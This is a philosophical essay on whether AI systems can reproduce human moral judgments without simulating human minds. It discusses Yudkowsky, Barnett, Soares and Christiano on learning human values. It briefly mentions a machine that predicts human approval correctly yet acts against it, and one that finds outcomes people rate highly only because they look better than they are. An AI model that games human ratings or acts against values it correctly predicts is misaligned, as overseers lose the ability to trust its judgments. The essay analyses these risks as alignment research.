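This reply seems right to me. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour can't be learned. Delphi did far better than guessing on situations it had not seen, which is direct evidence that everyday moral verdicts can be learned. Even if the theorem did cover human behaviour, it would not favour simulation, because it would rule out learning any human-like program from examples of behaviour, including one that simulates a mind. The theorem would not apply to an engineer who copied a brain directly, because the engineer would not be learning from such examples.

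### Reaching the same verdicts by different steps

Van Rooij and her colleague Olivia Guest also warn against treating AI models as explanations of the mind. According to Radboud University, they compare these models to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone understood what caused the tides. The tables predict the tides without explaining them or simulating the moon.

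Different procedures can compute the same function, as with Marr's calculators, so a program could in principle match people's moral judgments without going through the same steps. Stich and Nichols (1997) give an example in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*. Stich wants to predict what Nichols will believe after adding 123, 456 and 789 on paper. He could do the sum himself, get 1,368, and assume that Nichols will too. Stich and Nichols are willing to call this simulation because Stich puts himself in the same situation as Nichols, though they think the word covers so many different processes that it has become useless. But Stich could make the same prediction with a pocket calculator, which uses a different procedure from the one Nichols uses on paper.

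Putting oneself in another person's place can also give the wrong answer. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level. Most people who imagine themselves in that situation expect to refuse. Martin Davies and Tony Stone, in *Folk Psychology and Mental Simulation*, discuss how someone might correct such a prediction with information about what participants actually did. This improves the prediction, though the behaviour may remain just as baffling. A detailed enough simulation of a participant's brain would presumably predict obedience too, but a table of past results is much easier to get.

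The best practical argument for simulation is that a process following the same steps as a person should react to an unfamiliar case as the person would. Language models have failed on such cases, as when GPT-4o-mini condemned people for running a marathon. But a program might need to copy only a few of the steps in human moral thinking. A tide table fails when somebody builds a sea wall across the bay, but a model of the bay's currents could still predict the tides while leaving out nearly everything else about the sea.

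### How long is a description of human values?

Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value thesis is that no short formula captures what people care about. He illustrated it in 2007 with a machine that grants wishes. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the machine blows up the building, hurling her out. The wisher didn't specify that she should be alive. Adding that condition isn't enough, because she could be alive but horribly burned, and every further correction leaves something else out.

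He also held that a finite message could specify every judgment a person would make, because a brain has finite complexity. The length of the shortest computer program that specifies those judgments is called their Kolmogorov complexity.

This doesn't show that a program can reproduce moral judgments without simulating a human mind. A complete simulation of someone's brain is a finite program that produces all of that person's judgments, and it could be the shortest program that does so. Showing that a shorter one exists requires evidence that people's moral judgments are much simpler than the brains that produce them. That seems plausible, since brains also control balance, recognise faces and remember tunes, but it is an empirical claim.

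One argument that a computer model could hold human values uses the size of the human genome. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes about 775 megabytes. A commenter on the debate about GPT-4 described below argued that if human values come from evolution, as Yudkowsky thinks, they must be far less complicated than the genome. By the commenter's estimate, GPT-4 is about a thousand times as big as the genome, so it should have plenty of room for those values.

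But the genome contains instructions for growing a brain, not a list of what the adult will think. Identical twins can disagree about abortion, and a child who grows up among slave owners may learn to accept slavery. Parents, language and experience supply the rest, so the genome limits only what people inherit. A short description can also take an enormous amount of computation to unpack, as with the six-state Turing machine, which can be described aloud in ten seconds. So even if the genome were a short description of human values, getting moral verdicts from it would require simulating a brain growing up in some society and then simulating its thinking.

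### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI progress, argued that GPT-4 had made it look much easier to solve a famous problem, that of producing a function that people can consult and that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. A machine that understood human values would not be enough, since it might lie or say nothing. But people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, and it usually gave a sensible answer. It also tended to do what people meant, not just what they literally said. Barnett thought that later models could soon serve as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the problem was fully solved.

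Barnett was writing mainly about Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. He thought they had expected it to be hard both to write down a function that matches human judgment and to get a machine to pursue it. He wanted them to admit that the first task had turned out easier than they expected.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguishes what a machine can predict from what it prefers, and thinks the complexity of human values matters because somebody has to get all of it into the machine's preferences. Bensinger said that better language understanding would be a major reason for optimism only if someone could explain how to use it to control a much more capable machine. Another reply was that one could also write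 a very short program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this would solve the problem. A critic of this comparison pointed out that a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the context, while a language model built into the machine could access everything the machine was considering.

Soares disputed how much the answers to moral dilemmas reveal about human values. A person can know that a woman in labour whose car has a flat tyre needs an ambulance, yet not know what would make a good future for humanity. He thought the difficult part was finding goals that stay good when a powerful machine pursues them as far as it can. He recalled Yudkowsky's old worry that a machine might find outcomes that people would rate highly only because they look better than they are. The machine would then have misjudged what people value,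 even though it predicted their ratings correctly.

Barnett's argument supports the view that a program doesn't have to simulate a person to predict which everyday acts people will condemn, and the replies don't really challenge this. But a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the program will act on it, because it can label an act harmful and still carry it out.

Another commenter thought the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. Barnett meant what people say when asked, while Yudkowsky and Soares meant something closer to what people would conclude after a great deal of thought. A program can learn answers of the first kind from examples, but there are no examples of the second kind.

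### Judgments that people would reach only after long reflection

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful machine should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were, and it would act only where the results for different people agreed. This goal applies the theory in *The Meaning of Right* to a machine.

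Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed a more mathematical definition in 2012. Researchers would record a large amount of data about one person's brain and behaviour, and the definition would refer to the simplest model that reproduces the data. It then describes an imaginary situation in which the modelled person has a safe simulated environment, an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they like. The person can study, reflect and use the computer to run further simulations, including of other people. The machine's goal is to maximise the utility function that the person would eventually choose.

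The programmers would know the full definition without knowing which function it defines. Christiano did not expect anyone to run the simulation. A machine could instead estimate what the person would decide, just as one can be confident that the sum of a million positive numbers is positive without adding them up. It could probably work out, for example, that the person would not want everyone killed. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

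Running the simulation would take a great deal of computation. Suppose simulating one brain at normal speed takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, although estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second could then simulate one person at a thousand times normal speed, completing a thousand years of reflection in a year. Doing this for eight billion people one after another would take eight billion years. Nobody yet knows how to build an accurate model of even one person's brain.

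Estimating the result takes less computation, but small errors can add up. Suppose a learned model predicts each step in a person's reflection correctly 99% of the time. If one wrong step were enough to change the conclusion, the model would predict the conclusion correctly only 37% of the time after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and almost never after 1,000. Soares similarly argued that if a language model's picture of human beings were used in place of actual human beings, subtle flaws in how it models reflection could lead to very different ends. The calculation is too pessimistic if people tend to correct their mistakes and reach the same conclusion by different routes. Whether moral reflection works like that is unknown, and the order in which a person meets the arguments may affect their conclusion.

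Both proposals are also partly circular. Someone has to decide whose brain to model, what the person gets to read, whether they have company, and how to tell a good argument from one that is merely persuasive. A thousand years alone with a computer could make the person wiser or drive them mad, and to tell which, we would need a standard that is part of what the reflection was supposed to find. The same problem applies to "the people we wish we were", since some people wish to be more ruthless. This doesn't make the proposals useless, because it may be much easier to agree on decent conditions for thinking than on what conclusions to reach. Soares thinks an indirect approach of this kind is probably right in outline and that the difficulty lies in the details.

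If a copy of someone's brain were conscious, running it for a thousand years and then switching it off could be a serious wrong. One participant in the debate about GPT-4 said that such a copy would have preferences and moral standing just as humans do. But the philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The original person could consent to the scan, but the copy would have to live through the thousand years. Simulating how people would respond to slavery or torture might also involve simulating people who suffer them.

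In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested looking for a test that could certify that a computation is not a person. The test would not need to settle what consciousness is, and it could reject many harmless programs as long as it never passed one that was a person. A machine restricted to computations that pass could predict people without the risk of creating them, but it might have to give up the detailed simulations that long reflection seems to need. Christiano's definition avoids the problem as long as nobody runs it, but the machine must then estimate its result.

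### Could a learned model contain a partial simulation?

A language model may already go through some of the same steps as people, even though nobody designed it to. It learns by predicting what people write, which depends on what they believe and want. Suppose a story says a woman has hidden a letter from her husband. A model will predict the next page better if it keeps track of what the husband doesn't know. Keeping track of his heartbeat would help very little. Training could therefore produce a model that copies only some parts of human thinking.

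Whether a computer that reproduces moral judgments is simulating a human mind depends partly on the definition of simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two. On the first, a mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in important ways and has the function of doing so. On the second, simulation means reusing a mechanism for a new purpose, as people may do when they use their visual system to imagine a banana. The encyclopedia also gives the example of Rosanna, a super-reasoner who produces the same image by reasoning from detailed knowledge of how vision works. On the second definition, she isn't simulating anybody. If a mechanism has to be a particular kind of physical structure, such as a part of the brain, no computer could simulate a person in that sense, even by copying every neuron. For programs, it makes more sense to ask whether they follow the same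 steps as a human mind.

If a model made the same mistakes as people, that would be some evidence that it reaches moral judgments through the same steps. For example, people judge flipping the trolley switch more harshly after reading about pushing someone in front of the trolley, but reading about the switch first hardly changes their view of the push. A model that went through the same steps should show the same pattern. The results so far are mixed. Models share people's preference for harm by omission, but several also tend to say no whatever the question, which people don't. A model can also pick up a human mistake by reading many examples of it, so shared mistakes would be more convincing in new kinds of cases that nobody had written about.

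Researchers could also look inside the model, using a test like the one Heal describes, due to Davies, for whether a person unconsciously knows a theory. Each statement of the theory should correspond to a separate internal element, and changing one element should change all the conclusions that depend on that statement and no others. In Mikhail's moral grammar, for instance, one step is to work out whether a harm is a means to the goal or a side effect. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity in a model that seemed to record this, and altered it so that the model treated the harm as a side effect. The model's verdicts on pushing the man off the footbridge and on the surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor should then both become more lenient, but its verdict on an ordinary broken promise should stay the same. If only the footbridge verdict changed, the model had probably stored an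 answer to a famous example.

Even a clear result would show only that the model takes the step Mikhail describes. Calling the model a partial simulation of a human mind would also require evidence that people take that step, and the evidence for Mikhail's theory is still modest.

The result might not settle whether the model was simulating people or applying a theory about them. Heal imagines someone who carries a spare heart and runs experiments on it to predict how other people's hearts will behave. Each feature of the spare heart affects many related predictions, as a statement in a theory of hearts would. By Davies's test, the person therefore has an unconscious theory of hearts. By the same reasoning, a network whose parts worked like the steps of human moral thinking would be both a partial simulation of that thinking and an unconscious theory of it.
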